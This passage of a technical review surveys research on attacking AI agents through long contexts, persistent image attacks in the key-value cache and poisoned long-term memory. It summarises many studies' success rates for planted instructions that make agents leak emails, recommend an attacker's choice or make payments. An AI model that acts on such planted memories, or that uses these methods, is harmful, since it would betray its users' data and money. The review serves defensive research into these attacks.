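A model's refusals can also change just because its input is long. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks and harmless counterparts for agents with simulated tools. They put up to 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task. The filler was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks, and none of it was designed to weaken the model's safeguards. The main results below are for random tokens placed after the task.

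GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. But its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%, so some of these refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution.

Grok 4 Fast, by contrast, refused fewer harmful tasks as the context grew. It refused about 80% with no filler. The paper's abstract puts the rate at about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but its results section says the rate fell by half. At that length, the model also scored zero on harmless tasks, so it refused less without doing more harm because it could hardly complete any task.

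The other two models were steadier. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not fall as the researchers added filler. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only ten percentage points on harmless tasks, and its score on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of filler, possibly because it refused slightly less. This is the study's closest example of a model that stays capable while becoming less safe, and the effect was small.

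The harmless tasks help separate degradation from attack. If a long context lowers scores on harmful and harmless tasks alike, the model is getting worse at its work, whereas a jailbroken model still works well enough to produce the harmful result. An attacker might also try to exploit degradation, for instance by waiting until a context is very long, but Hadeliya and colleagues did not test that. They measured refusals and completed tasks rather than opinions, so their results don't show whether a model's stated beliefs shift as its context fills up.

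In the study, filler after the task did more damage than filler before it. For GPT-4.1-nano, coherent text did less damage than random tokens. In a small share of refusals, the agent refused only after it had started work, when it might already have called some tools. The study used the easiest version of each task, with hints and detailed instructions, so performance on harder tasks could drop more at the same context length.

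### Influence that remains after an image is gone

A suspicious item can still influence a model after an application removes it from the context, if the software keeps data the model computed while the item was there. As a model processes its input, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token, and it uses them to process later tokens. Software stores these numbers in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them. An application can remove an image but keep the cached numbers for the text that followed it, which the model computed with the image in context. These numbers are also carried state, but a filter that reads text cannot inspect them.

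Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They made tiny changes to an image so that the model would behave normally until someone asked a certain question, such as which stock to buy, and would then recommend the attacker's choice. The attacker needs full access to the model's weights to calculate how each pixel affects the output. The attacker must also control one image that the system will read, but does not need to know the rest of the conversation. The system has to keep the cached numbers after it removes the image.

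An earlier version of the attack, built for an image that stays in the context, never worked once the researchers masked the image so that later tokens could no longer draw on it directly. The attack's effect therefore does not persist by default. When the researchers optimised the image for persistence, the attack on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, succeeded about 80–90% of the time for a stock or a political party and 40–60% for a car or a phone. In one version of the test, the model had access to the image only during the first turn.

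The influence faded as the conversation grew. For the phone, success fell to about 20% in the longest conversations of the main test. Images optimised on longer conversations lasted better, and the number of attempts mattered here too. After 100 turns, 85% of the images still worked in the best of their three versions, but the average success rate over all three versions was 42%.

The researchers then added compaction, in which the model wrote a summary and the software discarded the earlier conversation but kept the summary's cached numbers. If the image was available while the model wrote the summary, the attack succeeded in 89% of conversations on average, falling from 96% immediately after compaction to 78% four turns later. If the image was masked after the first turn, the average was 70%. These are again best-of-three figures. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if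 the summary did not mention the attacker's choice, so reading the summary would not have revealed that choice.

In a further test, Dobre and colleagues kept the text of an attacked conversation but rebuilt the cache with the clean image in place of the altered one. The attack never succeeded, which shows that the influence was in the cache rather than the text. Recomputing the cache without the untrusted image therefore removes this channel, but it takes extra time and memory and may reduce accuracy.

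The attack has not been shown to work without access to the model's weights, or on any deployed product. Dobre and colleagues also did not test systems that discard the cache and start a new session with only the text of the summary. In such a system, the attacker could influence the new session only through that text.

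## Experiments on a single planted memory: whether it is stored, retrieved and acted on

A false claim aimed at a system's persistent memory does harm only if the system stores it, fetches it in a later session and then acts on it. The *write rate* is the share of planted claims that the system stores. The *retrieval rate* is the share of stored claims that it later fetches, and the *use rate* is the share of fetched claims that it acts on. Multiplied together, they give the attack's overall success rate:

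success = write rate × retrieval rate × use rate

Suppose one agent stores 10% of planted claims, fetches 90% of those and acts on 90% of what it fetches. Another stores 90%, fetches 10% of those and also acts on 90%. Both attacks succeed 8.1% of the time, so a developer could not distinguish the agents by overall success rate alone. The first agent is at risk from a more persuasive document, because it acts on 81% of the planted claims it stores. The second has already stored most of the planted claims, and its users are at risk when they ask about a subject that leads it to fetch one.

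Published attack success rates are hard to compare because some researchers count a success when the system stores the claim, and others only when it acts on it.

### Four ways into memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. They differ in what starts the write and what determines the content.

- **Explicit instruction.** Text that the agent reads tells it to remember something, and the agent stores what the text specifies.
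- **Standing policy.** The system prompt, which holds the developer's general instructions to the model, tells the agent to save useful information. The model judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** When the context window fills up or the session ends, the software condenses the history into persistent memory.
- **Experience turned into procedure.** After finishing a task, the agent writes reusable instructions for similar tasks, often called a skill.

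The false claim in the invoice email could enter through the standing policy or through compaction, even if it contained no command.

The same paper introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and runs it on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, with their default settings. After each session, a language model judge looked in the agent's memory for the attacker's claim or a paraphrase of it. Averaged across attack types, OpenClaw stored the claim in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. The gap was widest for plausible false facts that came without instructions, which OpenClaw stored 8% of the time and Hermes 65%. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* attributes this to Hermes's more permissive policy on what to save and its low threshold for compaction.

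These are write rates, although the paper calls them attack success rates. The paper also reports a "retrieval success rate", measured in a later session in which the user asks something related. This is the share of stored claims that changed what the agent did, so it combines retrieval and use. It averaged 17% on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of roughly 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

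Storing more malicious commands did not always lead to more harm. OpenClaw stored 68% of the commands worded to take effect once the user gave an ordinary word of agreement, but only 14% of those stored commands changed its later behaviour. It stored just 18% of plain commands, but 44% of those did. The two types of attack therefore succeeded about equally often, at 9% and 8%.

Both systems ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference between them must come from the software around the model, but other models may behave differently. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers placed the hostile text, labeled as untrusted, beside the user's request, so the agents did not have to fetch it. This may have made the agents more careful than they would be in normal use.

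### How often newer models store a planted claim

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues compared six models in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). The attacker controls a document that the user gives to an assistant, such as a web page or a shared file, but cannot read the assistant's memory and takes no part in later sessions. They built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with an attacker's goal. In 500, the goal was to change how the assistant talks to the user or what it believes about them. In the other 200, the goal was to change an agent's actions, such as how it uses its tools. A judge model counted a memory write as successful only if the stored memory had the meaning the attacker wanted.

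The researchers tested one arrangement in which the assistant saves memories itself with a tool, and another in which a separate memory manager reads the conversation afterwards and decides what to keep.

| Model | Behaviour goals, own tool | Behaviour goals, manager | Action goals, own tool | Action goals, manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
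| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands out, especially on action goals. The paper's text gives 15 successful writes in its 200 action cases, but the percentages work out to 13 with the tool and 11 with the manager. This discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. For every model tested, the separate manager stored fewer planted claims than the assistant's own tool did.

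How often a model stores planted claims depends partly on the software around it. GPT-5.5 stored fewer of them when Pulipaka and colleagues presented its documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's assistants. Claude remained comparatively resistant on action goals even in more permissive setups, so its safety training may explain some of the difference.

The quality of the attack matters at least as much. The figures above are for attack text that the researchers had improved through automated search. With a simpler method, a fake user review attached to the document, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of the behaviour claims through its own tool, while DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 79.0%. A write rate near 100% therefore applies to a well-prepared attacker and is weak evidence about the average hostile web page.

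The researchers also tried attacks by hand on the public web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of 25 worked on each. This is good evidence that the experimental setup resembles the products. But the researchers had picked these attacks from ones that already worked in the experiments, so 96% is not an estimate of Claude's write rate.

### Retrieval among other memories

To study the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put planted memories in a store alongside harmless ones, then opened a new session. They did this for 400 goals, including goals that a given model had rarely stored, so that every model was tested on enough cases. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory.

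In the main test, a separate model chose which memories to retrieve. It retrieved the planted memory for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. The attacker therefore depends on the user raising the subject, but some subjects are bound to come up, such as invoices at a business that sends them regularly.

Some systems don't select which memories to retrieve. Hermes loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt when a session starts, so a planted entry is always present. OpenClaw fetches memories only when the agent calls a search tool. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* gives this difference as a reason why planted claims had much more effect on Hermes. Because Hermes's retrieval rate is 100% by design, an attack on it can be stopped only when the entry is stored or when the agent acts on it.

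When a system retrieves only some of its memories, a planted memory has to compete with the others. The best evidence on this comes from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an attack called MINJA. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory. The agent stores past queries and its own reasoning, and later retrieves similar entries as examples to follow. The attacker uses only queries to make the agent reason as if one patient's records were filed under another patient's number. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may copy that reasoning and return the second patient's data.

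Medical, shopping and question-answering agents running GPT-4 or GPT-4o produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's queries on average. The attack then succeeded on 76.8% of test queries, with rates ranging from 57% on the hospital dataset MIMIC-III to 99% for a shopping agent running GPT-4o.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) quote these results as over 95% stored and over 70% successful. They asked whether the results would hold in a memory that was already in use, and attacked a medical agent running on two older, small models. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six harmless entries, two about the targeted patient and four about other medical matters, success fell to 6.67% and 0%, respectively.

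Sunil and colleagues' software ranked memories by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A harmless query that names one patient is closer to the doctor's question than an attacker's query that names two, so harmless records can fill all three places for retrieved memories. The researchers suggest that Llama followed the correct examples even though the false ones had entered memory, which would mean the attack failed at the use stage. This is uncertain because they use "injection success" to mean acceptance into memory in one passage and something closer to retrieval in another.

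The re-test covered a single pair of patients, and the attacker made only two queries before the doctor's question. Dong and colleagues had used 15 attack queries per pair and, in the medical tests, mixed them with 50 harmless ones, but none of those 50 mentioned the patient under attack. The re-test adds harmless memories about that same patient.

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of harmless queries. On MIMIC-III, the success rate fell from 69% with 25 harmless queries to 31% with 100. On a second hospital dataset it fell only from 96% to 89%, and for shopping it stayed at about 98%. They suggest that MIMIC-III queries are short and similar in form, which makes it harder for the malicious records to rank above the others. Competing records can weaken an attack, but a developer can't rely on this, because the number of them varies. A hospital's memory may hold dozens of correct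 records about one patient, while a personal assistant's may hold only one note on where the invoices go.

### Acting on a retrieved memory

Pulipaka and colleagues found that, for action goals with related requests, agents retrieved the planted memory 94–98% of the time. Once they had retrieved it, they took the action the attacker wanted at rates ranging from 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper's abstract describes the 60–89% figure correctly, but its introduction mistakenly gives it as the retrieval rate.

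For behaviour goals, the use rate ranged from 42% for GPT-5.4 to 85% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Models seldom applied a planted memory to an unrelated request, though they did so more often for actions (6–17%) than for conversation (0–6%). The researchers' explanation is that a relevant memory looks like useful background, and the model can act on it while still appearing to do exactly what the user asked.

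Multiplying the stages for two of the models, with related requests and memories saved through the model's own tool, gives a rough idea of where each one resists:

| Model and goal | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, behaviour | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, behaviour | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, action | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 4% |

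The two models are almost equally vulnerable on behaviour goals. GPT-5.4 stores nearly everything but ignores more than half of what it retrieves, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stores less but follows a larger share of what it retrieves. On action goals, Claude's protection comes almost entirely from not storing the false memory. If one reached its store another way, such as through a weaker model that shared the memory, Claude would act on it more often than not.

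These products are only estimates because they combine averages from separate tests. For GPT-5.4 on action goals, the same calculation gives 79%, which is higher than the end-to-end rate Pulipaka and colleagues report for any model on those goals. The end-to-end rates they report for related requests are 41.0–73.9% for behaviour goals and 3.0–66.0% for action goals. For unrelated requests, the rates are at most 1% for behaviour goals and 5% for action goals.

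The range of 41.0–73.9% thus covers only attempts to change how an assistant talks, in conversations that touch on the planted subject. It also seems to apply only when the assistant saves its own memories. With a separate memory manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 13.6% of the behaviour claims, and an attack cannot succeed unless the claim is stored.

### A test task that hid the leak

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) found three models that appeared to store an attacker's rule but never follow it, then showed that the test itself had made them look safe.

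Leong tested 29 endpoints, meaning specific model versions that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer over the internet. The experiment had 410 runs, ten for most endpoints and 40 for four of them. Each run had four sessions, and the software cleared the conversation after each one. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in a document store and save them to memory. The store contained a fake rule that required the agent to copy outgoing emails to the attacker's address. The second and third sessions were ordinary. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email about a project. A run counted as a leak if the agent sent an email to the attacker's address in any session.

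Seven endpoints leaked in at least nine of ten runs, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, o3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Another eleven leaked in some runs, and the remaining eleven in none. The reasons for the zeros differ a great deal, as these five endpoints show:

| Endpoint | Attacker's address in memory | Leaks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 runs | 0 of 40 | Stored the rule but sent no email to anyone |
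| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Usually saved something, but without the address |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Saved the address only as part of a security warning |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Saved nothing, and usually wrote that it was declining |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | A content filter ended the session before any decision |

Leong could tell these cases apart by reading the contents of memory after the first session. Counting calls to the save tool would have been misleading, because GPT-5.6-terra called it in eight of its ten runs.

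GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the attacker's address in memory in 40, 33 and 31 of their 40 runs, and none of them leaked, which puts an upper limit of about 9% on the leak rate for each. This may not show that they resist the attack, because an agent could do everything the user had asked without sending an email. The final task asked only for a draft and gave the agent no news about the project to put in it. These three endpoints sent an email in only one of their 120 runs, and it went only to the project team. GPT-5.4 was hardly ignoring the rule, since in 39 of its 40 runs its final reply named the attacker's address as a rule that applied.

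Leong then changed the last request to supply three project updates and ask the agent to draft the email and send it to the team. GPT-5.4 leaked in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. Every leak was an ordinary status email to the team with the attacker added as a recipient. A thousand more runs of the first task would have shown more precisely that its leak rate was near zero, but would not have revealed these leaks, because the agents in that task almost never got as far as choosing recipients.

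The follow-up changed both the content and the request to send, so it does not show which change mattered. Leong designed it after seeing the zeros and tested it only on these three endpoints and, for comparison, GPT-5.1. The results are no reason to think that an endpoint that refused to store the rule would also leak.

Whether an agent leaked also varied with how it had stored the rule. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6-sol leaked in all five runs where it had saved the rule as a plain instruction, but in none of the seven where it had added a note to verify the rule first. It also did not leak in the eight runs where the address was not in memory. The numbers are small, and the same cause might explain both the note and the cautious behaviour. Still, a write rate that counts every saved copy of the address equally would not show this difference.

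The experiment made storage easy for the attacker. The user had asked the agent to save any rules it found, so an agent that stored the fake rule was partly following the user's instructions. The document store held only three documents, two from the attacker and one sensitive project file, so the agent was unlikely to miss the rule. The tools were simulated, and Leong makes no claim about leak rates in deployed systems.

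The October 2026 version also replaces earlier results that were wrong. Because of a fault, the memory tool had saved a label and discarded the rule. When Leong put the fault back, GPT-5.1 leaked in 0 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 without it. An earlier round of tests on 21 models had found no leaks in 210 runs, but the agents in that round had no malicious document to retrieve. The draft-only task was the project's third source of misleading zeros.

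The two studies mostly agree where they overlap. Pulipaka and colleagues measured an 83% use rate for GPT-5.4 on action goals, which fits the follow-up far better than the original results of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the attacker's address in only one of Leong's ten runs, inside a warning, which matches the model's very low write rate for action goals in *Hidden in Memory*.

### Resistance to an immediate attack

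*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that ignore hostile instructions in the request where they read them also ignore them later. If they do, developers could use a simpler test instead of testing across several sessions. The study used seven models and 1,896 cases in a simulated tool environment. Each case had a direct version, in which the attack had to work within a single request, and other versions in which it had to work on a later request, through the conversation history, a stored memory or a skill. Fixed rules, rather than a judge model, determined whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

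These are the success rates for instructions meant to lie dormant until a later request:

| Model | Direct | Through memory | Through a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.1% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.9% | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.2% | 25.3% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 3.7% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 3.1% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
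| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.1% | 25.3% | 0.0% |

Direct attacks had the same low success rate against GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-Flash, but attacks through memory worked more than nine times as often on GPT-5.4 as on Qwen3.5-Flash. The ranking of two models can also reverse between tests. Li and colleagues point to Gemini-3.1-Pro, which did better than DeepSeek-R1 in the direct test and much worse when attacked through skills. In the memory test, those two models differed by only about six cases out of 162, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-Plus is a clearer example for memory, since it resisted direct attacks far better than DeepSeek-R1 but failed in 35.2% of the memory cases, compared with 21.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

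Some of these differences may come from the wording of the attack rather than from storage, because the researchers used a different template for each kind of carried state. The direct test does have some value, since Gemini-3-Flash, the model that did worst in it, also did worst when attacked through memory. But a low rate in the direct test is a poor reason to skip the longer test.

Some attacks are bound to have a low direct success rate. In one group, the planted instruction needs information that the agent doesn't have yet, so the agent has to ask the user for it during a later request. These attacks succeeded in 0.5% of direct tests, averaged over the models, and 31.5% of the time through memory.

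In a third group of attacks, the attacker plants a wrong detail instead of a hidden instruction, and the user later asks for something that relies on it. In one case, the user asks the agent to remove a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent deletes the product whose ID number the attacker planted. The agent uses the right tool on the wrong item, much as in the invoice example. These attacks succeeded in 14.1% of direct tests and 40.7% of tests through memory.

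A low attack success rate might mean that an agent is bad at its job, so Li and colleagues also measured how often each agent completed the user's own requests while under attack. Qwen3.5-Flash completed 66.0% and Gemini-3-Flash 65.2%, although attacks succeeded 11.2% of the time on Qwen3.5-Flash and 55.6% on Gemini-3-Flash. Inaction, the problem in Leong's first task, therefore doesn't explain Qwen3.5-Flash's lower rate. The researchers also repeated the attacks in OpenCode, an existing agent framework, with working file, database and web tools in isolated workspaces. About 40% of the attacks succeeded on each of the two models they tested.

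Their figures on writing again show how little the write rate alone predicts. Agents called the memory-update tool in 84.1% of runs with dormant instructions, and the attack succeeded in 32.4%. With wrong details they called it less often, in 70.3% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 40.7%. (This measure counts calls to the tool, which, as GPT-5.6-terra showed, do not always save what the attacker wanted.)

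The main test counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action followed on the very next request. Li and colleagues therefore retested the cases where the agent had written to memory but the attack had failed, using another request in a new session and planting nothing further. For dormant instructions on Qwen3.5-Plus, this raised the share of stored attacks that had succeeded from 41.0% to 85.6%. A second attempt can only raise this share, but about three quarters of the earlier failures now succeeded, far more than the 41.0% that succeeded on the first attempt, so something besides the extra chance must have helped. On Qwen3.5-Flash, the share rose from 8.5% to 18.3%. With skills, it barely changed on either model, rising from 27.2% to 28.6% on Qwen3.5-Plus.

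## Experiments over many sessions: how stored manipulation spreads, builds up and fades

In the *Plant, Persist, Trigger* experiments, a planted memory that failed on one request sometimes worked on the next. An assistant in regular use handles many more requests and writes new memories after each one. Over time, it may fetch a planted entry repeatedly, copy it into new entries, or stop fetching it because other memories match the user's requests better.

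In MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues followed this process through 155 series of tasks, called trajectories. Each trajectory has 3 to 60 sessions that share one memory. In the main tests, the attacker plants only one tool result, in the first session. Depending on the test, the attacker wants the agent to email a certain address, recommend a certain hotel, transfer $10 or send a direct message.

In 93 of the trajectories, all the tasks come from one area: office work, travel, banking or the messaging service Slack. Another 31 mix the four areas. The last 31 repeat the mixed tasks but start with a memory that already holds a long harmless history. The researchers ran all the trajectories with five open-source memory systems: A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora. Unless another model is named below, GPT-5.6 Luna ran both the agent and the memory system's own processing.

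A judge model checked whether the planted text was in memory after the first session and whether the system fetched it for later tasks. It counted exact copies, reworded versions and fragments, so some retrievals reported below delivered only part of the instruction. A later task counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted during that task.

### Why retrieval separates the memory systems

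These are the results for the 93 single-area trajectories, with attack text that the researchers had not optimised:

| Memory system | Write rate | Retrieval rate | Use rate | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% |
| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% |
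| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% |

The retrieval rate here is a share of all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never stored the instruction, so it already includes the effect of the write rate. Multiplying it by the rate at which the agent followed the planted text once it was in the context shows that the agent followed the text in 21% of later tasks with A-MEM (89.84% × 23.39%) and 7.8% with Graphiti (33.43% × 23.21%). The agent followed retrieved text about equally often with either system, so almost all of the difference comes from how often the text was retrieved.

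The systems' designs explain much of this. A-MEM stores each session as a note that keeps much of the original text, and it retrieves up to five notes at a time, including linked notes. Memora extracts short facts from a session but also keeps the session itself, and retrieving a fact can bring the session it came from into the context. In one example, Memora retrieved 12 facts and added seven linked sessions. The planted instruction was in one of those sessions but in none of the facts.

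Graphiti also keeps the full session, but its search returns only short statements about how people and things are related. In a banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the stored session contained the instruction word for word, but the retrieved statements did not. Graphiti's store contained planted text in 98% of runs, but the agent received it for only a third of later tasks.

Mem0 stores only the facts that a language model extracts, and in about 39% of runs this step lost the instruction altogether. When the instruction survived, Mem0 fetched it for roughly nine in ten later tasks, judging by the two rates. So Mem0 and Graphiti had nearly the same share of affected tasks, but for different reasons.

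Letta divides its memory into a small core, which the software places before every request, and two larger stores that it searches. An instruction that gets into the core is present in every later session, whatever the user asks.

The comparison is between whole products, which differ in more than how they store text. Mem0 can return 20 results and Graphiti 10, so these limits may explain some of the gap between systems. The test also favours retrieval because the memories were nearly empty. Of the 93 trajectories, 84 had ten sessions or fewer. In a five-session trajectory, A-MEM has at most four notes to choose from and can return them all.

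The use rate also depends on the model. With attack text improved by an automated search, GPT-5.4-mini received planted text from Graphiti for 38% of later tasks but followed it in only 0.3% of them. Letta with GLM-5.3-Flash fetched planted text for every later task, and the attack affected 15% of them. Graphiti had the lowest share of affected tasks with each of the four models tested, which makes its advantage more convincing. The ranking of the other systems varied by model.

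### Persistence and propagation

A system can fetch planted text long after the attack because the original entry is still there or because later sessions have copied it. Yang and colleagues call the first case persistence and the second propagation. To distinguish them, they compared the memory just before and just after the first session's write, and counted any new or changed entry that contained planted text as an original. Fetching an original later is persistence. Fetching an entry with planted text that a later session created or rewrote is propagation. One task can involve both.

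The researchers left retrieved memories out of the record from which the system writes new ones, so retrieving the text could not by itself create a copy. But if the agent followed the instruction and sent the email, its tool call entered that session's record, and the memory system could store it. Some systems also change old entries, as A-MEM may do when new notes arrive. A product that feeds the whole context back into memory, including earlier memories, might produce many more copies than these tests did.

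With the unoptimised text, systems fetched an original in 92–99% of the tasks where they fetched any planted text. They fetched copies in 18–40% of these tasks, usually together with an original, and copies alone in only 1–8%. So in this experiment the effect lasted mostly because the systems repeatedly fetched text that had been written once.

Copies still matter for cleaning up after an attack. If a defender traced the email and deleted the entries it had produced, some later tasks would still receive the instruction from a copy. This problem was larger with the improved attack text, since copies were present in 37–63% of the tasks for which a system fetched planted text.

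The improved text also raised the share of tasks affected from 21% to 44% with A-MEM and from 15% to 46% with Letta, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% with Graphiti. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the copies could also be a result of the agent following the instruction, because each time it does so it leaves a record that may become another copy. Deleting the copies during a run while leaving the original in place would help separate the two explanations, but the study did not test this.

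A related attack, MemoryGraft (Srivastava and He, 2025), plants malicious records of supposedly successful past work in an agent's long-term memory. An agent that learns from its experience may then treat these records as examples of how to do the job.

On all five systems, the optimised text succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent read it. With A-MEM, the attack succeeded in 19% of runs in that first session and in 44% of later tasks. A test that stopped after the first session would therefore have underestimated the attack. With the unoptimised text, the success rate was higher in the first session on every system.

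### Affected tasks and affected trajectories

The share of later tasks affected doesn't show how many runs an attack affects, so Yang and colleagues also counted the runs in which the attack succeeded at least once after the first session. With the unoptimised text, the attack affected 7.8% of later tasks with Graphiti and 7.9% with Mem0, but it succeeded at least once in 24.7% of runs with Graphiti and 14.5% with Mem0.

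With Letta, the attack affected 15.3% of tasks and 16.7% of trajectories. The closeness of these figures suggests that when the attack worked, it worked on most of the tasks that followed, as one would expect if the instruction had reached the core memory. With A-MEM, the attack affected 21.0% of tasks but 45.7% of trajectories, so it succeeded in more trajectories but, on average, on a smaller share of the tasks in each.

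Which measure is more useful depends on the harm. For payments it is the share of trajectories, because one unauthorised payment may be all an attacker needs. For biased hotel recommendations it is the share of tasks, because the damage grows each time the agent repeats one. Both matter in the invoice example, since one copied invoice leaks a client's details and twenty leak the business's whole client list.

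The share of trajectories with harm also depends on their length, because the same memory has more chances to cause harm over a longer series of tasks. A figure for trajectories of five or ten sessions is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an assistant that someone uses for a year.

### Fading among harmless memories

A planted memory might lose its effect just because time passes and other memories arrive. The 31 mixed trajectories are long enough to look for this, but comparing them directly with the single-area results would be misleading, because about three quarters of the later tasks in a mixed trajectory are outside the area the attack targeted. With A-MEM, the agent received the planted text for 82% of tasks within the area and 66% outside it, but followed it 27% of the time within the area and only 5% outside. Overall, 8.2% of tasks were affected, and this figure is low largely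 because the planted text often had little to do with the task.

Yang and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many sessions had passed since the attack. The share of affected tasks was lower from the 31st session onwards than in the first ten sessions for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora. With Letta it stayed at about 15% throughout, and Letta still fetched the planted text for more than half of the tasks. The figures for the latest sessions come from only six of the 31 trajectories, because the others end before the 31st session after the attack.

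A stronger test filled the memory before the attack. The researchers first had each system process between 38 and 62 harmless conversations, 48 on average, with roughly 500 messages in all. Then they ran the same mixed tasks. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for a memory that started empty and the second is for one that started with the history:

| Memory system | Retrieval rate | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected |
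|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |
| A-MEM | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Mem0 | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Graphiti | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0.00% | 37.90% → 0.00% |

The write rates hardly changed, but the systems fetched the instruction much less often, as one would expect if harmless memories took its place in the search results. With Memora and A-MEM, the use rate stayed at about 12%, so a fuller memory did not make these agents less likely to follow the instruction once they received it.

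Letta went from the highest share of affected tasks to none. It still fetched some planted text for about 8% of later tasks, but the agent never followed it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta moved into its core and how it summarised new material. This would also explain why the attack lasted so well on Letta when the memory started empty. An instruction that reaches the core stays in the agent's context, but it is less likely to get there once other material has filled the space.

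A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers planted the improved text halfway through the single-area trajectories instead of at the start. The share of affected tasks dropped from 46% to 7% with Letta and from 44% to 32% with A-MEM, but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21% to 25%. Even a few earlier memories thus protected Letta far more than they protected the other systems.

No attack on Letta succeeded, but the true success rate may not be zero. The researchers ran each of the 31 trajectories with each of the four attack goals, for 124 runs per system. Even if those runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.4%. The runs share tasks and histories, so the real uncertainty is larger. Another developer's settings could also give Letta a different core memory, and an attacker who adapted to a full memory might do better.

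The Memora result shows that an attack with a low success rate per task can still succeed in many runs. The attack affected 5.32% of later tasks but succeeded at least once in 45.16% of runs (56 of 124). Those 56 runs averaged about two and a half affected tasks each. If every later task had carried an independent 5.32% chance, the attack would have succeeded at least once in about 59% of runs of these lengths, so the successes were somewhat clustered.

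A user would be unlikely to notice the attack, because the agents completed almost as many of the user's own tasks with the planted text in memory as without it. With A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, however, the agents gave worse answers to questions about the earlier conversations after the attack, so the planted text could interfere with ordinary recall.

These results suggest that short tests with an empty memory can both overstate and understate the risk from an attack. In the mixed trajectories, they overstate the share of tasks affected by a factor of about 1.6 for Memora and 1.8 for A-MEM. A developer who tested only with empty memories would also have wrongly ranked Letta as the most exposed of the five by share of tasks. But a five-session test gives a planted memory only four later tasks to affect, so it understates the chance that the memory will affect at least one.

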